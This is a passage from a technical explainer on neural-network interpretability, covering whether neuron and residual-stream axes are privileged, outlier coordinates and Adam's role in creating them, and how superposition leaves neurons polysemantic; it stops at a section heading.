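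Brown and colleagues instead rotated the values just before each ReLU, in the experiment that left their network about as inaccurate as one with random frozen layers. Rotating and freezing even a single layer at a time raised the error significantly, and more so for deeper layers. Later layers cannot undo a rotation made just before a ReLU, because the ReLU sets some of the rotated values to zero.

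Brown and colleagues conclude that the directions of individual neurons are significant and that the network can't use an arbitrary basis. The second claim needs qualifying, because their experiment rotates weights that have already adapted to the ReLU's axes. Suppose a fixed rotation were in front of a ReLU from the start of training, with Gaussian starting weights and plain gradient descent. By the same symmetry that makes networks A and B equally likely, the rotated weights would start out and train exactly as ordinary weights do, so the network should learn just as well as one without the rotation. The accuracy loss shows only that trained weights fit the axes they were trained with.

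### Neurons from different training runs

The features that training aligns with the axes vary from run to run. Brown and colleagues measured this variation by training pairs of networks from different random starting weights. They matched each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other to maximize the total correlation. If the two networks had the same neurons in a different order, the average correlation would be close to 1.

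The neuron-matching score for two trained networks was far from 1, and it barely changed as Brown and colleagues widened a 20-layer ResNet up to 32 times. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched each other less well than two untrained ones. This is surprising because earlier work had found that averaging the weights of two wide networks, after reordering the neurons of one, reduces accuracy only slightly on small photographs, which could suggest that wide networks learn the same neurons. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging a trained network with a random one also does less damage at greater widths. They therefore attribute much of the improvement with width to wide networks tolerating noise, and not to better-matched neurons.

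Godfrey and colleagues reached a milder conclusion by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. They let the connecting layer reorder and rescale neurons, the changes that ReLU permits, but not mix them. Over 32 pairs of small networks with accuracies of about 91%, the joined network's accuracy came within 10% of the originals at all but one of the layers they tried. When the connecting layer could mix neurons freely, the joined network lost almost no accuracy. So neurons from different runs are related, but they aren't just reordered copies of each other.

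Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, measured how well the neurons of two networks matched before and after rotating one of the networks. The neurons matched better in their original axes, and the match declined gradually as the rotation increased. This held for early and late layers, for networks with different starting weights, for two architectures, and for networks trained on different sets of photographs. Khosla and Williams describe this as evidence that networks converge on similar, though not identical, bases.

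The findings of Khosla and Williams and of Brown and colleagues can both be true because the two studies use different baselines. Khosla and Williams show that the agreement is better than a random rotation would give, and Brown and colleagues show that it is far from perfect and that training doesn't improve it. In every run, some of the same features seem to line up with the axes of a ReLU layer, while much of the arrangement seems to be random.

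Some of that chance lies in the starting weights, because nothing in an ordinary layer distinguishes neuron 7 from neuron 12. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) show that making neurons distinguishable, for example by fixing some of each neuron's weights in advance, may not be enough to give each one a consistent role. If the inputs vary in only a few directions, a neuron with no connection to one input may be able to recover it from others that correlate with it, so many neurons can still learn the same feature. Some may need larger weights than others to do so, and weight decay then favours the assignment with smaller weights. Bürgin and colleagues assume that different runs often learn essentially the same features and differ mainly in which neuron learns which. The experiments by Brown and colleagues suggest that this is too optimistic for image networks,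 because neurons from different runs match poorly even under the best reordering.

Brown and colleagues increased agreement by copying the first few blocks of one trained network into another, freezing them, and training the rest from new random weights. Freezing two blocks was enough to raise the correlation between neurons significantly, both in a ConvNeXt and in an image transformer. What the later neurons represent therefore depends partly on what the early layers happened to learn. This does not seem to be because the running sum carries a shared basis from the early blocks to the later ones. Removing the activation function from the sum of a small ResNet makes it easier for a basis to pass through unchanged, but doing so made little difference.

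Retraining a network can change what individual neurons detect without much changing how many are interpretable. When Zhou and colleagues trained the scene classifier three more times from new random weights, the networks reached nearly the same accuracy and had similar numbers of detectors. A researcher who finds a lamp detector at neuron 13 therefore shouldn't expect to find one there after retraining, and the new layer may not have one at all, but she can expect about as many neurons that match some concept.

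## Special coordinates in the transformer residual stream

In trained language models, some coordinates of the residual stream stand out from the others, even though the transformer architecture gives none of them a special role. The architecture has no preferred coordinates because rotating the stream and adjusting the weights around it to match gives an equivalent network.

### Outlier coordinates

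Tim Dettmers, who works on running language models at low numerical precision, found that some residual-stream coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah later looked for the same effect in a 200-million-parameter language model whose stream has 1,280 coordinates. They ran about 131,000 tokens through the model and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its value ever went above 6 or below −6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers, and the number increased from earlier to later layers.

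Elhage, Lasenby and Olah concentrated on why these outliers lie on coordinates, which is a separate question from what they represent. A network might need a very large signal in its residual stream, but if that signal lay along a random direction, it would be spread too thinly for any coordinate to stand out.

The number of outliers depends on the choice of 6 as the threshold, so they also used kurtosis, which needs no threshold. For a list of numbers with an average of zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power. Fourth powers grow quickly, so a few extreme entries raise the kurtosis a lot. Samples from a Gaussian distribution have a kurtosis of about 3.

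The coordinates of an activation vector should also have a kurtosis of about 3 if the axes are arbitrary:

1. If the axes are arbitrary, each feature lies along a random direction.
2. To draw a random direction, one can draw an independent Gaussian number for each coordinate and then rescale the whole list. The coordinates of a random direction therefore look like Gaussian samples.
3. The activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the feature's strength. Scaling Gaussian numbers and adding independent ones gives Gaussian numbers again, so the coordinates of the sum also look like Gaussian samples.

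For example, suppose 1,279 coordinates hold Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and one coordinate holds the value 20. The coordinates' mean square is about 1.31 and their mean fourth power is about 128, so the kurtosis is about 128/1.31², or 74. A random rotation spreads the 20 across all 1,280 coordinates, contributing a typical magnitude of about 0.56 to each, and the kurtosis falls to about 3.

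The 200-million-parameter model behaved like this example. Its activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

A kurtosis above 3 is evidence that the axes are not arbitrary, but a kurtosis of 3 is not evidence that they are, because features aligned with the coordinates would also give 3 if their strengths followed a Gaussian distribution. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah think this is unlikely, because they expect most features to be absent most of the time. A high kurtosis is also weak evidence about a typical coordinate. In the example, one coordinate produces the value of 74, and the other 1,279 are pure noise.

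### Normalisation and rounding errors

LayerNorm is the only step in a standard transformer's forward pass that treats the residual stream's coordinates separately. But when Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained a model whose LayerNorm used one shared scale for all coordinates, the kurtosis was as high or slightly higher, so LayerNorm doesn't explain the outliers.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had instead suggested that rounding errors cause the special coordinates. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might do better if it kept large and small features in different coordinates. In the same paper, rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, which is evidence that a trained model doesn't rely on this separation. But rounding might still affect the gradients during training, so Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained two more models with fixed random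 rotations built in.

In the shared-rotation model, every layer applies the same rotation when it reads from the stream and undoes it when it writes, so the layers all compute in one set of axes while the stream carries information between them in another. In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write has its own rotation, so no two layers work in the same axes. Neither change limits the functions the network can compute, because a weight matrix next to each rotation can compensate for it. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model.

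| Model | Kurtosis in the stream's axes | Kurtosis in the axes where the layers compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far above 3 | The same axes |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as in the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

In the shared-rotation model, the outliers appeared in the axes of the layers' weights. If rounding errors in the stream's sums had caused them, they should have appeared in the axes where the computer does the adding. The outliers also depend on many layers using the same axes, since each layer on its own produced only a weak effect in the independent-rotations model. The equal losses suggest that a transformer doesn't need special stream coordinates to work well, and that these coordinates are a by-product of training.

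### How Adam can single out axes

After these experiments, the strongest remaining suspect was Adam, the optimiser that trained the models. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients (m) and one of recent squared gradients (v). It then changes the weight by

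−η · m/√v

where η is the learning rate. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Dividing by √v gives every weight a step of roughly similar size, whether its gradients are large or small.

Suppose an MLP neuron has two output weights, which write to coordinates 1 and 2 of the residual stream, and the loss falls fastest if these weights change in the ratio 1 to 0.1. Gradient descent changes them in that ratio. On Adam's first step, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value, so with a learning rate of η = 0.001 both weights change by 0.001.

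If we store the same network in axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient ratio of 1 to 0.1 becomes 0.64 to 0.78. Gradient descent takes the old step, rotated, so the two networks still compute the same function. Adam again changes both stored weights by 0.001. In the original axes, that changes the weight for coordinate 1 by 0.0014 and leaves the other unchanged. The two networks computed the same function before the Adam step but compute different functions after it, only because their weights were stored in different axes.

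This is why the symmetry argument for arbitrary coordinates works for plain gradient descent and fails for Adam, but it doesn't explain why features would line up with the coordinates. In the unrotated example, Adam took a change that was almost entirely along coordinate 1 and moved it away from the axis, onto the diagonal between the two coordinates. Adam does treat reordered or sign-flipped coordinates alike, but those changes map axes to axes and diagonals to diagonals, so this symmetry doesn't determine whether features will line up with the axes or the diagonals. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah offer no detailed mechanism and say they haven't conclusively shown that Adam is the cause.

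Researchers later trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer to write simple children's stories, with and without Adam. With Adam, the model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 during training. With gradient descent and momentum, which treats all rotations alike, it stayed near zero. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is why the comparison used such a small model. The result is good evidence that the optimiser matters in this setting, though a tiny model trained on very simple text may not be a reliable guide to large ones.

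Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces the broken rotational symmetry to Adam's squaring of individual gradient entries. Squaring the entries and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Singh also tested scalar-Adam, a variant that uses one shared average of squared gradients for all weights. Rotation doesn't change this average, so scalar-Adam adapts its step size without favouring any axes.

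To check this in training, Singh used a small transformer that learned addition modulo 47 and made a copy with rotated queries and keys inside each attention head. Both networks computed the same function at the start and saw the same data in the same order. Rounding errors alone would make the two networks diverge slightly, so Singh also trained a copy whose weights differed from the original by about one part in ten million.

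After one training step with Adam, the rotated copy's outputs differed from the original's about 10,000 times as much as the slightly perturbed copy's did. By the end of training, the products of the rotated copy's query and key matrices differed from the original's by 56% in relative distance. With gradient descent or scalar-Adam, the rotated copy never drifted further from the original than the perturbed copy did.

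Singh's experiment concerns the axes inside attention heads, not those of the residual stream, and it doesn't measure outliers or readability. But the squaring argument applies equally to the weights that write to the stream. That argument and the results from the children's-story models make Adam a convincing cause of the broken symmetry.

#### Other influences on outliers

*S2D* (Chavan, Lele et al., 2026) compared three image encoders, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, each trained more extensively than the one before. Outliers became more severe from each encoder to the next, which Chavan and colleagues attribute to prolonged training with AdamW, a common version of Adam that handles weight decay separately. The evidence for that cause is indirect, because the encoders differ in more than training length and nobody trained matching versions with another optimiser. The measurements also come from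 feed-forward layers, where the activation function already makes the axes special.

The same paper reports that Muon, an optimiser that passes Singh's rotation test, did not remove the outliers when it fine-tuned a model that AdamW had already trained. That fits the account above, because an optimiser that treats all directions alike does not specifically push a feature off a coordinate it already lies on.

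Adam may be only part of the explanation. RMSNorm divides the stream by its root mean square, so one very large entry shrinks all the others. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that transformers depend on outliers for this kind of rescaling. Models trained with Adam had much smaller activations when the paper's architectural changes provided the rescaling another way.

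The two accounts are compatible. The need to rescale could explain why the stream contains a very large signal, and Adam could explain why that signal lies on a coordinate. Rescaling can't explain the signal's position, because the root mean square depends only on the vector's length, so a large signal in any direction would have the same effect. Smaller activations are not evidence that the axes have become arbitrary, since a modest signal can still lie on one coordinate.

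### Do coordinates match other models, brains and linguistic features?

Outliers show that some axes are unusual, but inspecting individual coordinates may still be no more informative than inspecting random directions. De Varda and colleagues tested this on 12 models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters: four sizes of GPT-2, two of LLaMA-3.2, three of Mamba, and one each of Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Pythia. Mamba isn't a transformer, but it also has a residual stream.

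They compared each model's stream with a target, which could be another model, recordings from human brains or a set of linguistic labels. The matching works as follows:

1. Show the same sentences or words to the model and to the target, and record the responses.
2. For each unit of the target, find the single stream coordinate that correlates with it most strongly, positively or negatively, on one part of the data.
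3. Measure the correlation of each matched pair on other data, and average over the target's units.
4. Rotate the model's axes at random, and repeat the matching and scoring.

Even random axes can score well here, because each target unit is matched to the best of several hundred or more candidates. The informative number is the difference in score between the stored axes and the rotated ones.

To compare models, de Varda and colleagues used 627 sentences to match Pythia with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia trained from a different random seed. The average correlation was 0.27 with the stored axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the correlation fell in all 12 pairs. The second Pythia matched best, at 0.30, but its correlation fell by about as much as the others, so a shared architecture doesn't seem to cause the drop. The 12 results are not fully independent, because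 Pythia is in every pair.

The brain data came from nine people who read the same sentences in an MRI scanner, in two experiments. The target units were voxels, small cubes of tissue, in the regions that respond to language. After rotation, the correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 (17%) in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 (27%) in the other, and all 12 models did worse in both. These correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. In the selected voxels, two sessions with the same sentences had average correlations of only 0.089 and 0.131.

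The linguistic targets bear most directly on interpretability because they are properties that people can name. Three were tests of whether a coordinate separates well-formed items from ill-formed ones: invented words with correct or incorrect endings, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and true or false category claims such as "caterpillars, and other insects" and "caterpillars, and other gems". The other two were human ratings of about 13,000 words, covering how strongly people experience what each word names through six senses and how pleasant, exciting and controllable they find it.

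| Target | Average fall in correlation after rotation | Stored axes did better in |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain responses, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain responses, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
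| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

The stored axes thus have a small but real advantage over random ones on average. De Varda and colleagues also used gradient descent on the training data to search for the rotation that gives the best match. On held-out data, the rotation they found scored higher than the stored axes for every model and every target.

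The gap between the stored and best axes was comparatively narrow for the brain data. When de Varda and colleagues included every voxel in the language regions, the random, stored and best axes scored 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in the first experiment and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the second. The stored axes' scores were therefore about a third of the way from random to best. The gap was large for models and linguistic features, where a single rotation, fitted to all the linguistic tasks at once, reached correlations between 0.58 and 0.78.

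That last comparison is demanding for the stored axes because, unlike them, the best rotation is learned from labels. It can place a direction that tracks grammaticality on one coordinate and a direction that tracks pleasantness on another. Still, a researcher who has labels for a property would do much better to learn a direction than to search the coordinates.

De Varda and colleagues also trained linear classifiers and regressions to predict the linguistic labels from all the coordinates together. In every model, a few coordinates carried much more of the weight in the stored axes than in randomly rotated ones. They suggest that concentrating information this way could limit interference between features, but they didn't test that.

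#### When the advantage appears

De Varda and colleagues used checkpoints from the training of Pythia models to find when the stored axes gain their advantage. They compared pairs of same-size models with different random seeds, at 29 points in training and five sizes. Before training, the advantage was 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero, as expected from the algebra of the architecture. By the end it had grown in all five sizes, to an average of 0.014. Most of the growth came after about step 30,000 of 143,000.

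De Varda and colleagues propose that this learned advantage comes from the MLP neurons. The architecture privileges individual neurons, and theory gives some reason to expect independently trained networks to develop similar ones. Each neuron has one output weight for each stream coordinate, and Adam scales the updates to those weights separately. A stream coordinate that receives most of its input from a few neurons could take on their response pattern. Coordinates in different models would then resemble each other because the neurons do.

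This account depends on a few neurons coming to dominate a coordinate, and Adam's separate scaling doesn't obviously cause that. Adam's first steps are about equally large for every weight, which would seem to have the opposite effect. De Varda and colleagues present the idea as a possibility and suggest testing whether the most privileged stream coordinates get their input from privileged neurons.

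### Could a few outliers explain the advantage?

If the advantage came entirely from the 20 to 60 outlier coordinates in a typical layer, it would not be evidence about the others. De Varda and colleagues don't report a comparison without those coordinates. They did exclude outlier tokens, which caused a related problem. In most models, the first token of a sentence, and the last one when it was punctuation or a special token, had activation vectors orders of magnitude longer than those of other tokens, and this inflated the results.

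The advantage is unlikely to come entirely from outliers matching each other, which could happen if each model had a few large coordinates that responded to the same things. The score is an average over all units of the target, and 60 outliers are less than 5% of 1,280 coordinates. To raise the average by 0.021 on their own, the outliers would each have to gain about 0.45 in correlation, going from around 0.25 to 0.7.

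High-variance coordinates could also make the stored axes score higher than rotated ones by making the rotated axes worse. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 across sentences and the other 1,279 have a standard deviation of 1. After a random rotation, that one coordinate contributes a component with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to every new coordinate, about two thirds of the variance. The rotated coordinates become correlated with each other, so the target's units have fewer distinct candidates to match. The stored axes would then score higher even if the other 1,279 coordinates pointed in arbitrary directions.

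Scaling every coordinate to the same standard deviation before the rotation would prevent this, but scaling afterwards would not, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. De Varda and colleagues standardised the coordinates, but their description doesn't make clear whether they did so before or after rotating.

Some evidence suggests that outliers aren't responsible for the advantage. In the 200-million-parameter model of Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, outliers became more common in later layers, whereas the advantage in the comparison between models stayed nearly constant, at about 0.02, from a quarter of the way through the network to the end. The two results come from different models, so the contrast is only suggestive. Repeating the rotation test without the outlier coordinates, or with every coordinate on the same scale before rotation, would be easy and would probably show whether outliers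 are responsible. Until then, the advantage is well established for the set of stored axes but not for a typical coordinate.

### Special, convergent and interpretable axes

Apart from its architectural sense, the word "privileged" covers at least three properties in this literature. Two are convergence and interpretable content, which de Varda and colleagues distinguish, and the outliers add unusual statistics:

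| Property | What it means | Evidence in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Special | The axis has unusual statistics compared with random directions | Outlier coordinates and high kurtosis |
| Convergent | A similar axis appears in independently trained models or in brains | Correlations of 0.27 against 0.25 between models, and a fall of 17% and 27% for brains |
| Interpretable | The axis tracks a property that people can name | Falls of 0.018 to 0.054 for linguistic features |

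A coordinate that only increases the residual stream's norm before normalisation would be special but probably uninterpretable. If every model had such a coordinate, it would also be convergent. "Interpretable" is a strong word for what de Varda and colleagues measured, because they tested only whether a coordinate tracks a property better than a random direction does.

A special direction does not have to be a coordinate. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) uses "privileged" for the direction that corresponds to the token the model currently predicts. This direction changes with the text.

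Convergence has attracted the most attention in neuroscience, where researchers also disagree about whether single neurons or whole populations carry information. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested for convergence in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, a conference presentation that later became an article in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They found consistent axes across people, across networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of sensory input. They also report that these axes have practical benefits, such as needing fewer active neurons and less wiring to the next stage.

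Some artificial neural networks develop units selective for faces or places, even though they lack people's biological reasons to care about faces or places. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* therefore tests whether structural constraints such as activation functions could be responsible, by training image classifiers towards or away from the axes of a reference network.

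According to de Varda and colleagues, the stored axes in the vision and hearing networks that Khosla and colleagues studied come much closer to the best rotation than those of language models. They suggest that language may require the same hidden state to represent many things at once, from grammar to meaning, leaving less room for each axis to represent a single property. But the difference might have more to do with architecture than with language, because convolutional networks apply activation functions to the coordinates of their layers, while no activation function is applied to the residual stream of a language model. Running the same test on the MLP activations of the nine transformers among the 12 language models would help separate the two explanations.

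### Which necessity claims fail

The residual stream has no basis privileged by architecture, but Adam provides a reason to expect its axes to differ from other directions, and the stored axes of 12 models track linguistic properties better than random axes on average. So if "privileged" means privileged by architecture, the expectation claim is false as a general rule, because there can be reason to expect single coordinates to be more readable than random directions even without a privileged basis. The well-posedness claim also fails here, as it did for networks A and B.

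The exception is small, however. Searching the stream's coordinates for one that tracks grammaticality should yield a correlation about 0.02 higher than searching a random set of axes, which is far too little to justify treating the coordinates as the network's features. The expectation claim is still a good approximation for the residual stream, and the evidence on image networks suggests that an activation function makes a much larger difference.

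The argument was useful because it let researchers decide from the architecture alone where to look for meaningful coordinates. If "privileged" also included axes that training has singled out, the residual stream would have a partly privileged basis, and the outliers and the matching results would no longer be counterexamples to the claim. But researchers would then have to train the model and run a rotation test first, and by that point they would already know whether its coordinates are more readable than random directions.

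## Why superposition leaves neurons hard to interpret even in a privileged basis

Even in a privileged basis, a transformer's MLP layer may represent too many features for a researcher to label each neuron with a single feature. Suppose a layer has 5,120 neurons and represents 100,000 features, each of which activates at least one neuron. The average neuron then responds to at least 19 features, whether or not the activation function privileges the neuron basis.

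Nobody knows how many features a language model represents, but the number is probably very large. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the researchers who wrote the paper. Their names presumably make up far fewer than one in a million tokens, so a neuron that responded to only one of them would almost never activate.

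### Why rare features can share neurons

A 5,120-dimensional space has at most 5,120 directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, which is a false signal along one feature's direction when a different feature is present. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so a feature of strength 10 would add about 0.14 to the reading of another.

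Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often features occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, work through the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and each is present on a fraction p of inputs, independently of the other. The layer stores only their difference,

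h = f₁ − f₂

and the next step reads the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only f₁ is present, h is 1 and the two readings are 1 and 0. If only f₂ is present, h is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1. The readings go wrong only when both features are present, because h is then 0 and both seem to be absent.

Both features are present on a fraction p² of inputs, and the layer then gets both wrong, so the average squared error is 2p². A layer that stores f₁ exactly and always treats f₂ as absent has an average squared error of p. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.005, and dropping f₂ gives 0.05. The two errors are equal at p = 0.5, and sharing is worse for more common features.

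This works only because of the ReLU in the readout. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of h recovers half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues explain why a purely linear model never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x through a narrower hidden layer and rebuild it on the other side:

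h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a learned bias that shifts each output. With five equally important features, two hidden dimensions and each feature present 5% of the time, the trained directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart.

Suppose one feature is present at strength 1 and every direction has length 1. The reading along each direction is the cosine of its angle with the active one:

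| Feature | Angle from the active feature | Reading | After a bias of −0.31 and a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The active one | 0° | 1 | 0.69 |
| Its two neighbours | 72° | 0.31 | 0 |
| The two others | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the two readings of −0.81 on its own. It would let the two readings of 0.31 through, so the bias has to lower them to zero first, which also takes 0.31 off the real signal. Elhage and colleagues report that trained networks compensate by making the feature directions longer. With a length of 1.2, for example, every reading grows by a factor of 1.44, and a bias of −0.45 leaves a signal of about 0.99 with no interference. Weak signals still lose much of their strength, and a feature at 0.5 would come out at 0.27.

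Shi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the total squared overlap between unit-length directions. The pentagon reaches this bound, so rearranging its directions would not reduce the total.

The scheme fails when certain features occur together. If two features 144 degrees apart are both at strength 1, each has a reading of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the feature between them has a reading of 0.62. With directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.31, the output shows both real features as absent and the feature between them as present. When each feature is present 5% of the time, only 2.3% of inputs contain two or more of the five. If each were present 50% of the time, 81% of inputs would, and such errors would be frequent.

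A rotation can put each feature on its own coordinate when the features are at right angles, but not in the pentagon, which has five features and only two coordinates. For example, if we turn the pentagon so that one feature lies along the first axis, the first coordinate still responds to all five features and the second responds to four.

But this hidden layer has no privileged basis. It has no activation function of its own, and rotating W by O doesn't change the output because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. So we can't tell from the pentagon whether a privileged basis would have kept the features separate.

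### Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer

Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx) and each coordinate of h is a neuron. They gave the network ten features and five neurons, and made errors on each feature count 0.75 times as much as errors on the one before. These networks were hard to train, so the researchers trained 1,000 at each feature frequency and examined the one with the lowest loss.

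| How often each feature is present | What the five neurons represent | Neurons with a single feature |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | One feature each | 5 |
| 20% to 50% | Three have one feature each, and two share three features | 3 |
| 15% | Two have one feature each, and three share five features | 2 |
| 12% | One has its own feature, and four share six features | 1 |
| 5% to 8% | Five share eight features | 0 |
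| 4% or less | Each feature activates a pair of neurons | 0 |

The hidden layer has a ReLU, and therefore a privileged basis, in every row. But the top row is the only one where all five neurons are monosemantic, meaning that each represents one feature, and there the network ignores half of the features. When features are common, sharing neurons causes constant errors, and dropping the least important features does less harm. As features become rarer, sharing causes fewer errors and the network represents more features. In the bottom row, it represents each of the ten features with a different pair of neurons, using every possible pair of the five.

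The row where two neurons represent three features is the easiest example of sharing to follow. Suppose feature A has weights (1, 1) into the two neurons, B has (1, −1) and C has (−1, 1). After the ReLU, A alone gives (1, 1), B gives (1, 0) and C gives (0, 1). The first neuron is active for A or B and the second for A or C, so neither represents a single feature. Together, they still identify which feature is present. For instance, a later neuron can detect A by adding the two values and subtracting 1.

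Without the ReLU, the features could lie along any directions, and the individual weights were hard to interpret. Adding the ReLU made each feature correspond to a small set of neurons, and Elhage and colleagues could tell which ones directly from the weights. The privileged basis therefore made the layer easier to understand even where it did not make single neurons understandable.

An acknowledged weakness of this toy model is that copying features from input to output doesn't require a ReLU in the middle, so training bypasses the ReLU where possible. If the hidden layer has its own bias, training makes all the biases positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

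They therefore trained a second model to output the absolute value of each feature, which does require a nonlinearity. One feature needs two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network with three features and six neurons learned this arrangement. With 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when features were common, but many became polysemantic when features were rare. At intermediate frequencies, the neurons for the most important features tended to represent only those features.

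Many of the shared neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features. Elhage and colleagues describe one pattern in which a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), and the output layer multiplies the result by ½ for feature 1 and by 2 for feature 2. If x₁ is 1, the neuron's value is 2 and it correctly adds 1 to the first output. If x₂ is −1, its value is ½ and it correctly adds 1 to the second output. When x₁ is 1, it also wrongly adds 4 to the second output, but another neuron then pushes that output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

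A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate this neuron most would see feature 1 every time and conclude that the neuron was monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues note that many neurons in language models similarly look interpretable from their strongest activations but also respond to other things, often more weakly.

### What automatic descriptions captured in real models

Researchers observed polysemantic neurons in trained networks before they had a theory to explain them. Black and colleagues trace the observation to 2016 and quote a 2017 article by Olah and colleagues about a neuron in an image classifier that responded to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. In toy models, training tends to let features overlap when they rarely occur together, because they then seldom interfere with each other. This may explain such combinations.

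The best-known attempt to label every neuron in a language model is OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 saw passages in which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. It then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

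OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. A later audit found about 1,700 neurons with explanations scoring above 0.8, or 0.6% of the neurons.

That percentage doesn't measure the share of interpretable neurons, because some of the failures were the explainer's. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and scores rose when it revised its first attempts. Bills and colleagues also found that training the explained model with a different activation function improved the scores, so the choice of nonlinearity seems to matter as well as having one. Other failures may have come from neurons that were too polysemantic for any short description or that responded to something people have no word for.

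One comparison suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the neurons themselves. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* applied the same kind of scoring to 40 to 150 directions of each type in an MLP layer. Directions learned from the activations, chosen so that only a few are active at once, scored higher on average than neurons or random directions. The explanation method was the same for all of them, so a weak explainer can't account for the gap.

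#### Do the good explanations hold up?

A high score didn't guarantee a good description either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), the audit that counted 1,700 neurons, tested the descriptions of a sample of 300 of them in two ways. The researchers wrote sentences containing words that fit the description and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large corpus for phrases that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them.

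Only 64% of the phrases that fit a neuron's description activated the neuron, and the descriptions covered 50% of the phrases that activated it. One neuron, described as "days of the week", was active for "Wednesday" in one test sentence but inactive for "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The scoring method explains much of the discrepancy. Each score used ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only for "2000" and its explanation is "2000 and 2001". The ten passages will almost never contain "2001", so the explanation can score perfectly even though half of it is wrong. The passages would also rarely reveal a secondary feature that activates the neuron weakly, like feature 2 in the absolute-value example.

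But the two error rates don't measure polysemanticity directly. A phrase that activates the neuron but falls outside the description may belong to a second feature, or the description may have missed part of the first one. Huang and colleagues also used a strict test, counting any activation above zero.

They also ran interventions. In one, they had the model complete "The year after 2023 is" but replaced the value of a supposed "year" neuron with its value from a prompt about a different year. They found no evidence that the neurons caused the behaviour their explanations implied. This finding applies to these neurons and tasks, and other researchers have had more success tracing computations through MLP neurons.

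#### Counting polysemantic neurons

Later estimates of how many neurons are polysemantic vary, partly because they depend on the measure. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) took the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations for each class in a data set. For IMDB, a data set of film reviews, the sets for positive and negative reviews overlapped by more than 60%, compared with 30% for random sets. The paper treats the shared neurons as polysemantic and argues against assigning a concept to a whole neuron. However, a neuron that responds to film vocabulary would appear in both sets even though it represents one thing, so the overlap probably overstates polysemanticity.

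*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) describes a related error. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" may be active for both rivers and money, and a measure based on meanings would count two concepts even if the neuron responds only to the word. Some neurons that researchers have labelled polysemantic may therefore have a simple description at another level, such as words.

Even allowing for these measurement problems, a privileged basis is not enough to make neurons easy to interpret. GPT-2 XL applies a nonlinearity to each of its 307,200 neurons, but most were hard to describe, and this holds even if the true share with a good short description is many times higher than 0.6%.

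### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

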